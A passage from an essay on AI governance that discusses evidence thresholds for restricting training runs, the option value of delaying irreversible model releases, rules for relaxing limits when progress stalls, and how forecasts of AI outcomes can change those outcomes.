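In the invented example of the ministry's three policies, restriction was better than capacity only if the chance of acceleration was above about 58%. One alarm leaves the chance below that threshold, but a second, independent alarm of the same quality raises it to 69%. The ministry could respond to the first alarm by sending inspectors and preparing an order, and to the second by restricting the largest training runs.

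Steps that nobody can undo need stronger evidence. Suppose a company can release a model for anyone to download, and the model has a 90% chance of being safe. The release gains 5 points if the model is safe and loses 30 if it isn't, so releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30, or 1.5. Waiting is better if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe and the delay would reduce the gain from a safe release by 1 point. The expected value is then 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. Economists call the difference option value.

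Restrictions can also close off options. If a government shuts a laboratory for two years, the laboratory may lose the staff who know how its systems work. A federal law that stops the 50 American states from making their own AI rules would also stop them from responding if the federal rules turned out to be too weak. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei says he wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

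### Rules for relaxing

If AI progress levels off, rules designed for acceleration will impose burdens with little benefit. Legislators usually find it easier to add a rule than to repeal one, so the original law should state the conditions for relaxing it. The level that switches a rule off should be clearly below the level that switches it on, or small measurement errors could switch it on and off repeatedly. A measure that tracks the best result so far can't fall, so a rule based on one should instead relax when the rate of progress drops below a set minimum.

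A ministry might suspend its limits on large training runs if Epoch AI's index gains less than 7 points in each of two successive years. The ministry should require new measurements, not just the absence of a new record. A rule that relaxed the limits after six months without a record would have done so during the gap in METR's chart, while the time horizon was still growing.

The American benefit law shows another way such a policy can fail. A state could usually keep the extra weeks of benefits only if its claims were at least 20% above their average in the same period of the previous two years. By 2010 unemployment had been so high for so long that many states no longer met this condition, although millions of people were still out of work. Congress had to let states compare with a third, earlier year. An AI rule tied only to recent growth could lapse in the same way when progress slowed,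 even if the models had already become dangerous. The rule therefore needs a condition for how capable the models are as well as one for how fast they are improving.

Suspension is also safer than repeal, because most of the stalled technologies in AI Impacts' list eventually started improving again. The ministry could lift the burdens on companies but keep its testers and its dormant powers, so that L stays short. If the service that users receive gets worse, the limits on training might not need to change, since the best models inside the companies may be as capable as ever.

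Before relaxing its rules, the ministry should also check whether they caused the plateau. If a limit on training runs is holding AI back while chips and methods improve, lifting it could allow several years' worth of progress at once.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything. The government imposed a lockdown, and far fewer people died in that first wave. The lower number didn't refute the estimate, which assumed no response. A forecast is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent the outcome, and self-fulfilling if it leads them to bring it about. A prediction that AI will stall could be self-fulfilling if it frightened investors into withdrawing the money that progress depends on.

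The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can sometimes allow for its own effect. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in the published forecast prompts enough caution to lower the chance by half a point. The forecast p is correct if

p = 40% − p/2

which gives about 27%. Their result requires people to respond gradually, and triggers are designed to make them respond suddenly. If the government acts whenever the forecast is 30% or more, and acting cuts the chance to 10%, no published number is right. A forecast of 40% makes the chance 10%, and a forecast of 10% leaves it at 40%.

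Forecasters can account for a policy's effect by publishing two probabilities of disaster, such as 40% if the government doesn't act and 10% if it does. However, only one of them can be checked against what happens. If the government acts and no disaster follows, the 10% forecast scores well, but nobody learns whether the 40% forecast, which justified acting, was right. Evidence about the 40% has to come from elsewhere, such as a country that didn't act, or earlier predictions from the same model about things the policy couldn't affect.

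Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to change if companies coordinate to slow down, so a fall in AI's share of research might reflect an agreement rather than a limit of the technology.

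Forecasters whose date for superintelligence passes could always say that the warnings led to policies that delayed it. Gould and Bostock's estimate limits how much delay they can explain this way. If a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, a forecaster who uses their model can blame the wait for a four-month error, but not a three-year one. Anyone who makes a dated forecast about AI can state in advance how far each likely policy would move the date.
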